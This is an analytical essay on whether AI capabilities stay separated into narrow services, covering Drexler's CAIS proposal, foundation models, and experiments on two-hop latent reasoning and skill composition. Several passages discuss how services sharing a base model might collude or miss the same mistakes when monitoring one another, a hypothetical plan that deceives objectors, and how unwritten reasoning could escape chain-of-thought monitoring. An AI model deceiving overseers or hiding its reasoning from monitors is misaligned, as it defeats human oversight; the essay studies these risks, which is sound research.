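Shah's doubt comes from the history of machine learning. In computer vision and then in language, networks that learned a whole task from examples overtook systems that people had divided into parts, and by 2019 the same seemed to be happening in robotics. Such modular systems tend to arrive earlier and need less computing power. Shah therefore expected services to come first and a single general system to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it.

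Drexler answers that a component with broad experience of its own subject will often do better than one that learned only within a single application. A driving system rarely sees a child chase a ball into the road, but a system that has studied playgrounds has seen children chase balls many times. This is a good argument against learning to drive from roads alone, but it supports training one network on roads, playgrounds and everything else just as well.

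In the comments under Shah's post, Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI safety, asks what would stop people from building an agent out of services as soon as they could. They would include a long-term planning service, remove the step where a person reads the plan, and pass the plan straight to other machines. Dai adds that limits on the planner might not carry over to its plans. For example, a bounded request for a plan to cure cancer could still produce one that involves deceiving anyone likely to object.

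Shah concedes that the drive for power could reappear in the plan a service writes instead of in the service itself. He suspects that this is easier to deal with, since people can inspect a plan and ask the service to interpret their request sensibly, but he admits that he finds it hard to say why. Drexler writes that services would make general agents easier to build, and that someone probably will build them unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that strong defensive services will already be in place by then. Dai doubts that there would be enough time to prepare them before general agents arrive.

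### One model, adapted many times

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early general language model, about a month after Drexler's report appeared. Since then, developers have increasingly made services by training a foundation model, one large network that learns from very broad data, and then adapting it to each job. Neither Drexler nor his first critics described this approach in detail. Adapting the model may take some further training on examples, known as fine-tuning, but often it takes only a written instruction and a few tools.

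The reason is mostly cost. Suppose a developer wants N services. Training one from scratch costs s, training a foundation model costs G, and adapting that model to one job costs a. The totals are:

- separate training: N × s
- shared model: G + N × a

The shared model is cheaper once N is larger than G / (s − a). If, for illustration, G is $1 billion, s is $50 million and a is $1 million, the shared model becomes cheaper at the 21st service. Each service after that costs $1 million instead of $50 million, so it becomes worthwhile to automate many jobs that would not justify the cost of their own specialist.

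Drexler also asked what objective could train one network in very different subjects. Predicting the next word in a huge and varied body of text turned out to work for chemistry, law, programming and customer complaints together. Ngo's remark about shared faculties helps explain why, since a network that has learned to follow an argument in one subject can learn the next more easily.

Foundation models are compatible with CAIS as a description of how people use AI. Customers still buy translation, coding help and customer support as separate products with separate limits. General ability makes focused products easier to create, because the developer of a booking assistant no longer has to train it to use English. But the assistant can now do many things besides booking.

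### Narrow in its role, broad in its weights

A hospital could build a booking assistant from a general model, instruct it to arrange appointments and discuss nothing else, and give it only a calendar and a way to message patients. In daily use the assistant would look like one of Drexler's services, but the model's weights would still hold the abilities to write code, keep accounts and persuade people. Someone could call on those abilities by rewriting the instruction, and a patient might manage it with a cleverly worded message. If the hospital later added a tool for running programs, the assistant wouldn't need any training to use it.

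None of this applies to a scheduling program trained only on appointments, which can't write code no matter who asks or what tools it has. The 2019 safety claim relied on each service lacking other abilities and having a limited task. Building services from a foundation model mostly removes the first condition.

Drexler lists six ways developers can constrain a system without understanding its internal workings. Not all of them apply to an adapted general model.

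| Drexler's measure | Specialist trained from scratch | General model in a narrow role |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the information the system learns from | The developer chooses all of it | The model already knows about most subjects |
| Distil it, by training a small model to imitate a larger one | Leaves less room for unneeded knowledge | Helps if the small model learns only the task and then replaces the large one |
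| Restart it from a saved state | Clears what it picked up during the last task | Works as well, unless the scaffold keeps a memory |
| Train it with a focused curriculum | Gives it few other abilities | Improves one ability and may leave the rest in place |
| Build complex services out of specialists | Each part lacks the others' skills | Each part may be able to do the others' work |
| Optimise it hard for the task | Strips out what the task doesn't need | Shapes its behaviour in the role, on top of a model built for breadth |

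Restarting is the only measure that remains mostly intact, but it separates episodes rather than abilities. Distillation could restore the separation between abilities, but only where a company has a reason to pay for it.

A common origin also weakens Drexler's case that AI systems can monitor one another. He argues that harmful collusion is hard to sustain among many systems with different histories, different information and opposed roles, when each makes one-off decisions that the others mostly can't observe. Collusion gets easier when the systems are few and similar. Services adapted from the same foundation model share most of their history. A proposer and a critic with the same base might also overlook the same mistake without colluding. Developers can reduce the problem by using base models from different companies, but they have few leading models to choose from because training one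 is so expensive.

### Drexler's later answer

Drexler now puts more weight on how people organise AI systems. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he draws together two years of writing on the subject. He argues that intelligence is a resource rather than an entity, because developers combine various models into larger systems, copy them across machines and use them in thousands of roles. In his account, systems with several components have become dominant, and orchestration (deciding which component does what and where its results go) has become central.

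Drexler recommends a design modelled on human institutions. Several AI planners compete to propose and criticise plans, and people choose among the plans with AI advice. Specialised systems then carry out limited parts of the work with set budgets and authority, while others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. He observes that space agencies send spacecraft to the Moon even though no one in them understands the whole spacecraft or controls the whole project. He thinks such an arrangement can be trustworthy even if its components aren't, because they have opposed roles and no single one is critical.

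The separation now lies in each component's permissions and inputs. This addresses the problem of foundation models better than anything in the 2019 report, because it doesn't require limiting the components' knowledge. The planner may contain detailed knowledge of how to move money, as long as it has no access to the bank account.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* also addresses what AI systems are inclined to do. It argues that they don't inherently have a drive to survive, because developers train them to perform tasks. Drexler accepts that people may build unified agents and that deception by AI systems is a real risk, though he regards deception as a problem for engineering and governance.

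The separation between roles in such a design is only as strong as the enforcement of their permissions. Human institutions also get some protection from differences in skill, because the accountant couldn't do the engineer's job. If a general model fills every role, it has the skills for all of them, and only limits on its access keep it to the one it was assigned.

It also matters what coordinates the components. A general model that decides as it goes which components to call and what to tell them is the kind of overseer Ngo feared, with both the broad understanding and the reach that worried him. There is no such overseer if ordinary software passes each result along a fixed route. Companies will be tempted to use a general model because it is more useful for unfamiliar work.

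Orchestration also weakens the protection that poor coordination between specialists would offer, since joining their work is its whole purpose.

### Where specialists still pay

The cost comparison so far left out the price of running a model. A large general model costs more per use than a small one that does a single job, and a company with enough work can earn back the price of a specialist:

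uses needed = extra cost of building the specialist / saving per use

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a specialist translator costs $2 million more to create than an adapted general model and saves a fifth of a cent on each document. It pays for itself after a billion documents. That takes ten days for a company translating a hundred million documents a day, but almost three years for one translating a million a day, and by then a better general model will probably be on sale.

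Specialised services make most sense for simple, repetitive, very high-volume work, such as translating web pages or sorting images. Most of the abilities that matter for gaining power are different. Strategy, negotiation and keeping a client's trust involve a small number of very different cases and require knowledge of many subjects. A safety plan that relies on the market to produce specialised services would therefore get them mainly for the tasks where they are least needed.

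The expert networks that Drexler cites also narrow the difference in running costs. A general model built this way uses only a small part of its weights for each word, so a wider range of abilities needn't make every answer more expensive.

Drexler's report also contains an early direct comparison between specialists and a more general system. Google had trained separate translation networks for single pairs of languages. It then trained one network on 12 pairs, with the same 278 million weights as a single-pair network, and it came reasonably close to the best of the specialists. Later multilingual networks were much larger and beat the earlier single-pair ones. The comparison is limited because translating from French and translating from Korean are much more alike than translation and accounting.

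The DeepSeek and Qwen training reports give more relevant evidence about what developers prefer. Both teams trained specialist models and then merged them, and the Qwen team did so partly to avoid the request routing central to Drexler's map of tasks. This does not prove that the merged models are better than each specialist in its own field, but both companies had something like a small CAIS in-house and decided that a single model was the better product.

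### Which parts of the 2019 picture have held

Several parts of Drexler's proposal match how AI is now developed and sold. Developers still mostly release models with fixed weights and make improvements in a separate process. AI helps to build new AI systems, but no single system rewrites itself. Companies sell AI by the task, surround it with tools and checks, and combine several components in one product. Shah predicted that a single network would usually outperform a collection of specialised services, which has held up for the models themselves but less clearly for the products built around them.

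Drexler's forecast was wrong on the point that matters most for power-seeking capability. He wrote that developers would build, or readily could build, substantially distinct systems for translation, aircraft design, hacking and military strategy. They mostly haven't, because one model that has learned about all four is cheaper than four specialised models.

"Readily could" is still true, but it now describes a possibility rather than the direction AI is taking. In 2019 Drexler presented CAIS both as a description of where AI was going and as advice about where it should go. He called it fortunate that the two agreed, since people adopt safety measures more easily when these don't work against the industry's momentum. The two no longer agree on separate weights. A hospital can still have a booking assistant that can't write code, but someone would have to pay extra to get one.

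## Facts learned apart: the two-hop experiments

If one general model can fill most of the roles that Drexler wanted to give to separate services, it matters whether the model can combine what it has learned for each role. The most controlled evidence comes from experiments with facts, which are much easier to teach separately than abilities.

Suppose a model has learned from one document that Ada is married to Ben, and from another that Ben was born in Cork. "Where was Ada's spouse born?" is a two-hop question, because the model has to identify Ada's spouse and then recall where he was born. Researchers call Ben the bridge. A person who knows both facts can answer easily, but language models often can't unless they write out the steps. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong, counting only those where it knows both facts.

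Real facts make the gap hard to measure because a model may use a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because it has often seen her name and that country in the same texts, without working out the year. They drop questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, but nobody outside the big AI companies can fully check for such overlap, since the companies don't publish their training data.

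### Invented couples

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 fictional chains, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth.

For 450 of the chains, the training data contained the two separate facts and the two-hop question, answered both immediately and with written steps. This gave the models plenty of practice at combining facts as the test required. For the other 243 chains, the models saw only the separate facts, in 30 different wordings and never in the same document. The test consisted of two-hop questions about those 243 chains.

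All four models recalled the separate facts reliably. They also did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, although GPT-4o, oddly, did worse than GPT-4o-mini. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

A model can give a wrong answer and still assign the right one a fairly high probability. Balesni and colleagues checked for this in Llama and Qwen, whose probabilities they could inspect, and found no sign of it. Throughout training, the models assigned the correct city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other answers.

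The researchers also tried two fixes. A language model passes text through its layers in a fixed order, so it can't look up the spouse's birthplace if the layers that store birthplaces come before the ones that store marriages. If this were the whole problem, the order should be right by chance about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%. They forced the right order by training only the lower layers on marriages and only the middle layers on birthplaces, and the model still failed. Next they rewarded the model for internally representing the spouse's name partway through the layers. It learned to do this for the chains it was trained on, but not for the others.

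Writing out the intermediate step avoids both difficulties. Once the model has written that Ada is married to Ben, "Ben" is part of the text it reads, and it only has to recall where Ben was born.

### When the models could answer at once

Balesni and colleagues found three conditions in which Llama 3 8B Instruct could at least sometimes combine two facts without writing out the steps.

- The two facts always appeared in the same training document. This is the weakest evidence of real joining, because the model could have learned a direct link from Ada to Cork.
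- Both facts were in the prompt, mixed in with the facts of ten other chains. Here the model doesn't have to recall anything from its weights.
- One fact was invented and the other was real. The researchers taught the model, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created that person's favourite language.

The last condition is the most informative, since no shortcut could connect a fictional person to a real programmer. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If it could always combine the facts it recalled, it should have answered nearly 65% correctly. It therefore combined them roughly a third of the time, a compositionality gap of around 70%, compared with almost 100% when both facts were invented.

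Balesni and colleagues were surprised by this difference and left it unexplained. The difference shows that the complete failure with invented facts is partly a result of how the models learned them. They learned the invented facts in a short round of fine-tuning on a few hundred couples, whereas a model learns about programming languages over months of training on varied text.

### Why knowing both facts isn't enough

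Two papers from 2026 suggest an explanation. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer network from scratch on made-up symbols, so that they knew exactly what it had seen. The network learned all the individual facts but practised two-hop questions on only some of them. It could then answer new two-hop questions if the fact needed for the second lookup had also been used for the second lookup in a practice question. Otherwise it failed, however long it was trained.

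In the example, the lower layers work out that Ada's spouse is Ben, and the upper layers then have to get from Ben to Cork. But a network that was trained on "Ben was born in Cork" only as a separate fact has never needed its upper layers for this, because the lower layers find Cork and the upper layers only learn to turn it into an output word. Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring how well a simple linear formula predicted the network's final state from its state at the fifth layer. The predictions were almost perfect for single facts and much worse for two-hop questions, where the upper layers have more to do.

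They then fixed the failure in two ways. First, they gave the upper layers extra training on single facts, presented in the network's internal form instead of as symbols. Second, they made the upper and lower halves of the network share the same weights, so that the text in effect goes through the same layers twice. The bridge then re-enters at the bottom, and the layers that store Ben's birthplace can retrieve it, much as they can when the model writes "Ben" down.

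*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question in ordinary English. The researchers invented biographies for 100,000 people, gave each person a friend and an enemy, and trained small models from scratch on the biographies. Some people also appeared in texts that combined facts, such as a statement about when someone's friend was born. The rest appeared only in texts that stated each fact separately.

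| | Single facts | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who appeared in combined texts | 99% | 76% | 1% |
| People who appeared only in separate facts | 82% | 1% | 1% |

These figures are for the most successful of nine ways of writing the combined texts, none of which helped with people who had appeared only in separate facts. Models trained without combined texts about anyone could know 97% of the single facts about these people and still get almost every two-hop question wrong. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a general method for joining facts. The three-hop results support this, since a general method should have helped at least a little with three-hop questions.

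Both papers are consistent with the programming-language result. Scala has probably appeared in many texts that mention it indirectly, for instance as the language a piece of software is written in, so a model has had practice using it as a bridge, but no such practice with an invented spouse. But this is an inference from small networks, the largest of which, in the work by Karmim and colleagues, had 774 million weights. They note that large models are trained on long documents in which related facts often occur together, which might serve the same purpose.

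### Newer models

Combining facts without writing out the intermediate steps is hard even for fairly large models when their training is limited. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). He then gave them three people's birth years, told them which of these people shared a birth year with each of three others, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. The best models answered about half of the questions correctly, compared with a third for guessing among the three years, and lost most of that advantage when he added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

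The leading models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions that combine real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. He chose facts that rarely occur together and questions with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Anthropic's Opus 4 got 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of the three-hop questions right, and no model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

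For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, Greenblatt measured these scores with filler text, the numbers from 1 to 300, added after the question. The filler gave the models more room to compute but no new information. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score from 46% to 60%.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle longer chains. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, most of them puzzles he wrote himself. In one series, the models had to find a capital city, the inventor its airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. Subramani lengthened the chain by adding steps at the start.

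| Starting point | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube, whose furthest-downstream capital is Belgrade | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace, which is Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% |

This was an informal test, with 20 to 50 attempts at each question. But Astra's results would be hard to explain by memory alone, because Subramani made up many of the questions and OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning on any attempt.

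Astra's improvement may come partly from its design. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covers reports that the model loops text through its layers, as in the fix that Zhang and colleagues found. Subramani suspects that looping gives Astra several chances to retrieve a fact. He says OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence, and he finds this unconvincing because it doesn't identify a mechanism. The results from small networks make his guess plausible, but nobody has compared Astra with an otherwise identical model that doesn't loop.

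Greenblatt and Subramani both used facts that the models learned in their original training. Their results therefore show that the gap has shrunk for well-known facts, but they do not show whether Astra could combine two invented facts it learned separately through fine-tuning.

### Agents write things down

The results with written steps matter most for the argument about general models, because most working agents can write out intermediate steps. Models could use two facts together when they wrote down the result of the first lookup, but storing both facts in the same weights was not enough. An agent that manages a company's servers might look up the account used to pay for them, write down its name, and then look up who can approve a payment from that account.

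Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured what 14 models could do without this kind of written reasoning. They expressed the results as a time horizon, meaning how long a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. The horizon was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. For software tasks where models can write out their reasoning, the horizon doubled about every six months. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

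Astra has since raised the figure without written steps to somewhere between eight minutes and an hour, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026). Astra got nearly everything right on so many of the existing tests that the researchers had to add ten imaginary harder ones and assume it would fail them all.

A smaller compositionality gap probably makes little difference to which facts an agent can combine if it can write as much as it likes. It matters more for how much of the process other people can see. Balesni and colleagues studied the subject partly because people could catch a harmful plan by reading the chain of thought if models had to write down every intermediate step. Ward and colleagues think three minutes of unwritten reasoning may be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction, but probably not for complicated long-term thinking about power. This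 is less reassuring for Astra because its horizon is longer.

The two-hop experiments are also easier than real work in one respect, because the wording of the question shows which facts to join. A model asked for the birthplace of Ada's spouse only has to identify the spouse and then recall where that person was born. An agent trying to keep a server running has to notice for itself that an unpaid bill matters and that paying it will require an account. Written reasoning helps here too, since the agent can list what it needs and what it knows, but a model could answer every two-hop question correctly and still be bad at noticing which facts matter to a task.

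Abilities may also be harder to combine than facts. The intermediate answer "Ben" is a single word, and once the model writes it down, it has everything it needs for the next lookup. Some results of skilled work are just as easy to pass on, such as a password, an account balance or the name of the person who approves payments. But an email that persuades an engineer to accept code has to be persuasive and technically correct in the same sentences, so the model must use both abilities at once. Experiments on combining separately trained skills test more directly whether abilities are harder to combine.

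## Skills trained apart: experiments on combining them

A model with many separate skills can combine them in far more ways than any developer could demonstrate. The number of ways to choose k skills out of N is:

C(N, k) = N! / (k! × (N − k)!)

One hundred skills form 4,950 pairs, and a developer could write an example of each. But they form 75,287,520 sets of five. A model that handles most of those sets almost certainly wasn't trained on all of them, so it must be combining the skills in some sets for the first time.

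### A writing test with random ingredients

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) based a test, *Skill-Mix*, on this argument. They listed 101 language skills that Wikipedia covers, such as metaphor, modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q) and the red herring (an irrelevant distraction). They also listed 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. The model is given k skills and one topic, all chosen at random, and must write a sensible text of at most k − 1 sentences that uses every skill. For example, it might have to fit a metaphor, a red herring and a modus ponens into two sentences about sewing.

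Because of the length limit, some sentences must combine two skills, just as an email may need to be both persuasive and technically correct. This isn't easy for people either. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

A second model grades each text, with one point for each skill and one each for topic, sense and length. Every model gets three attempts at a request, and the best one counts. With GPT-4 as the grader, these were the shares of requests that earned full marks:

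| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

All three models are long out of date, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. But Yu and colleagues also used the scores to estimate whether GPT-4 was producing combinations of skills that were absent from its training data, and that calculation still matters. Counting sets of skills isn't enough to make this estimate, because a training corpus contains tens of billions of sentences and some skills are very common.

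They therefore removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text mentioned it by name. GPT-4 still got full marks on 12% of requests with five skills and 8% of those with six. They then estimated how often a given combination of skills and topic would turn up in a large collection of web text:

expected appearances = sᵏ × t × L

Here s is the average frequency of a skill, t is the average frequency of a topic, and L is the number of sentences. With upper estimates of 0.0144 for s, 0.0022 for t and 50 billion for L, the result is about 0.07 for five skills and 0.001 for six. So the web text would contain a match for at most 7% of the five-skill requests and 0.1% of the six-skill requests. By this estimate, the combination of skills and topic was new to GPT-4 in more than a third of its successful five-skill texts and nearly all of its successful six-skill texts.

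The calculation treats the skills as independent, an assumption the researchers checked only for pairs. It also uses public web text in place of GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI hasn't published. If the real corpus was twice as large, the five-skill result would no longer be evidence of anything. The six-skill result would hold even if the corpus was dozens of times larger.

### Teaching small models to combine

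GPT-4's scores don't show how it learned to combine skills. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Zhao, Kaur and colleagues studied this by training two much weaker models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, on texts that GPT-4 had written for the same kind of request.

The 101 skills were split by type into 53 training skills, all literary or rhetorical, and 48 held-out skills from other categories, including logic, common sense, physical knowledge and reasoning about other people's minds. The training set had 4,077 texts with one skill, 6,277 with two and 3,603 with three. The single-skill texts covered all 101 skills, but the texts with two or three used only the 53 training skills, so the models were trained on the held-out skills only in single-skill texts.

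These are LLaMA's scores on combinations of held-out skills:

| Texts used in training | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| One skill | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One or two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| One, two or three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

The second row is the most informative. If failures are independent, a model that succeeds with each skill 87% of the time should succeed with three at once about 66% of the time (0.87³). LLaMA did so 5% of the time. The length limit accounts for some of this shortfall, since three skills have to fit into two sentences. But the limit was the same in the last row, where the score rose to 37% on skills LLaMA had never seen combined.

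Mistral improved more than LLaMA. After training on texts that each used up to three skills, its score on held-out skills rose from 8% to 49% for sets of three, from 1% to 26% for sets of four and from 1% to 13% for sets of five. Unlike LLaMA, it also improved noticeably when trained only on single-skill texts, scoring 20% on sets of three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mistral was already better at combining skills, so it gained more from a clearer grasp of individual ones.

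LLaMA also learned more per example from texts with more skills. It scored 1% on sets of four skills drawn from all 101 after training on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills, and 11% after training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which had three.

GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the results, so it might have favoured models that imitated its style. Zhao and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus grade the tests again and found the same pattern, with higher scores. They acknowledge a more serious limitation, which is that the skills are fairly similar. Even metaphor and logic are both skills used in writing a sentence, and they have more in common than bookkeeping and server administration do.

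### Reinforcement learning on separate skills

The models in that experiment learned from finished examples of combined skills. In reinforcement learning, a model usually gets no such examples. Instead, it makes several attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that reached the right answer. Researchers have disagreed about whether this method can teach a model to combine skills it learned separately.

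Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) got mostly negative results in *OMEGA*. They wrote programs that generate mathematics problems, each requiring one method, and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two methods at a time, never on a problem that needed both. In one pairing, the model learned to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of a polynomial. It was then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

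The model got much better at most of the separate skills. Its accuracy on one kind of geometry problem rose from 13% to around 80%, and on a kind of probability problem from 6% to 22%. Accuracy on the combined problems mostly rose by 6 percentage points or less, and for the pairing of common factors and roots it didn't rise. The two largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing either skill in those pairings with a similar one made the gain much smaller.

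These problems require an unusually strict kind of combination, because Sun and colleagues chose ones that a model can't solve by using one skill and then the other. One example asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer, x² + 1, has no real roots, so a model can't find it by comparing the real roots of the two polynomials. Besides the two skills, the model needs the insight that polynomials have factors much as whole numbers do. A model could fail this test and still pay a server bill, which takes only a series of steps that each use the result of the one before.

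### Learning f(g(x))

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested the simpler kind of combination and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing repeated letters or reversing the order, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16, so a model can't guess what a function does from its name and can't have read about it before.

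The experiment had two stages:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned every function separately. It saw the definitions while it produced worked answers, and the researchers then trained it on the correct answers with the definitions removed.
2. The model practised by reinforcement learning, with only the function names in view. One version practised single functions, another practised pairs and a third practised both.

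In a pair, the second function takes the output of the first as its input. If the first removes repeated letters and the second reverses the string, "tiheass" becomes "tiheas" and then "saehit". The second stage used only some of the functions and the test used the others, so every combination in the test was new.

After training on single functions, the model got about 90% of single functions right but fewer than 25% of pairs. If its errors had been independent, it would have got about 81% of pairs right (0.9²). It got almost no chains of three or more right. After training on pairs, it got 64% of new pairs right, about 30% of chains of three and 15% of chains of four.

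Practice on pairs also changed the kinds of errors the model made on chains of three functions, which Yuan and colleagues used another model to sort. After practice on single functions, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its answers, for instance by computing only one function, and misunderstood how the functions fitted together in more than a third. After practice on pairs, it never ignored the combination, and its most common error was a mistake within a single function. So it had learned to recognise that a problem had several parts and to carry results from one to the next. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points to similar requirements for models that learn from examples in the prompt, which have to recognise the composition and match each skill to the right step.

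This ability carried over to a different task. In Countdown, a number puzzle, the player combines a given set of numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of both tasks, then gave it practice in combining string functions only. Its accuracy on Countdown puzzles with three numbers was 35%, compared with 17% without that practice and about 20% after practice on single functions. A model that had practised combining string functions but had never learned the Countdown basics failed completely, so the skill seems to transfer only when the model already knows the basics of the new task.

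Yuan and colleagues attribute the *OMEGA* results to Sun and colleagues' training, which never rewarded combining skills. This is plausible, because when Yuan and colleagues trained a model only on single functions, much like the *OMEGA* set-up, it failed in much the same way, even though the problems needed no special insight. The two papers' results therefore agree about what happens without practice at combining skills, and their main conclusions differ mostly because only Yuan and colleagues provided that practice.

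### When reinforcement learning has nothing to reward

A third result is harder to reconcile with the first two. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that reinforcement learning on combined problems improved a model only if it had already been trained on some worked examples of such problems.

The task was arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, where counting starts again at 0 after 10 and random symbols stand in for the numbers. Some problems require finding the result of a few operations on a starting number, and others require finding the starting number from the result. A combined problem links several of these, using the answer to each part as a number in the next.

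Krishnamurthy and colleagues first trained two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions, one with two-part problems included and the other with only single-part problems. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part solutions improved substantially, and the other didn't improve. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability to combine skills but doesn't create that ability from scratch, and they note the tension with Yuan and colleagues' results.

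The difference probably lies in how often the models succeeded at the start. Both experiments used methods that compare a group of attempts at the same problem and learn nothing about solving it if every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Yuan and colleagues made 16 attempts per problem and started with pairs, which their model could often solve if it had enough tries. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, about 81% of problems yield at least one success to learn from. Krishnamurthy and colleagues made eight attempts per problem, used a much smaller model and went straight to problems with at least three parts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, fewer than 1% of problems yield one. The 10% and 0.1% figures are only illustrations, but they show how the same method can work well in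 one experiment and do nothing in the other.

Another possible reason is that the smaller model learned to stop after one problem. It trained on its worked solutions up to 20 times, and in one version every solution ended after a single problem. Starting the reinforcement learning on two-part problems would help separate the two explanations.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* also fits this account. In its experiment, a network first learned chains of simple steps for rewriting symbols, so it already had some practice with sequences. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then enabled it to solve new problems that it had rarely solved before this training, even when allowed many more attempts.

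### New shapes and longer chains

A model that goes from chains of two steps to chains of four might only have learned to make chains longer, not to arrange known steps in new ways. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separated these two abilities using Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which every solution has a definite structure. For example, A ÷ B + C and A ÷ (B + C) use the same operations in different arrangements.

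Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers, then tested them on puzzles with more numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the models found at least one correct answer for 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six.

To test new arrangements, the researchers removed every puzzle built on A ÷ B + C or its four-number extensions from the training set. The smallest model still learned to produce these solutions. It could already write such expressions before training, but it hardly ever used them for the right puzzles. Reinforcement learning on expressions of other shapes taught it when to use them.

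The models still did best when the work divided evenly, as in (A + B) × (C + D), and often did worse when the complicated part came last. For example, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) makes 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, but a model writing it from left to right has to write the division sign before it has worked out the divisor on the page. When a four-number solution divided one number by an expression of three, the smallest model was right 61% of the time, compared with 88% when each side of the division had two numbers. The largest model was right 80% of the time in the first case and 91% in the second. Park and colleagues suggest that the same difficulty may affect work with software tools, though they didn't test this. An agent planning a long project also has to choose early steps whose value depends on later ones, but it can usually write a draft first and revise it.

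Every Countdown puzzle with three or more numbers needs at least two operations, so these models' training involved combining operations throughout. Their success is therefore consistent with the failures in *OMEGA*.

### Single steps against whole tasks

He, Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026). They trained some copies of a model on single steps and others on whole tasks, for the same number of training steps, and tested each copy on both. The tasks involved data structures, which are standard ways for programs to organise information. A single step might be to insert 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A whole task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

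They used three kinds of whole task:

- The model repeats one operation, such as insertion.
- The model switches between insertion and deletion, using the result of each operation in the next.
- The model works out several branches separately and then merges their results.

Training on single steps improved performance on those steps but did little for whole tasks, while training on whole tasks improved both. The difference was larger when the model had to switch operations, and largest when it had to merge branches. In the merging tasks, every version of the model was almost perfect at the single steps. Yet as the problems got longer, the version trained on single steps soon dropped to nearly zero accuracy on the whole task. The version trained on whole tasks did much better, though its accuracy also fell sharply.

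The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the switching tasks showed the same pattern with two models from other developers. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because a whole task uses each operation several times, giving more practice. But extra practice can't explain the merging results, since the models had almost nothing left to learn about the single steps.

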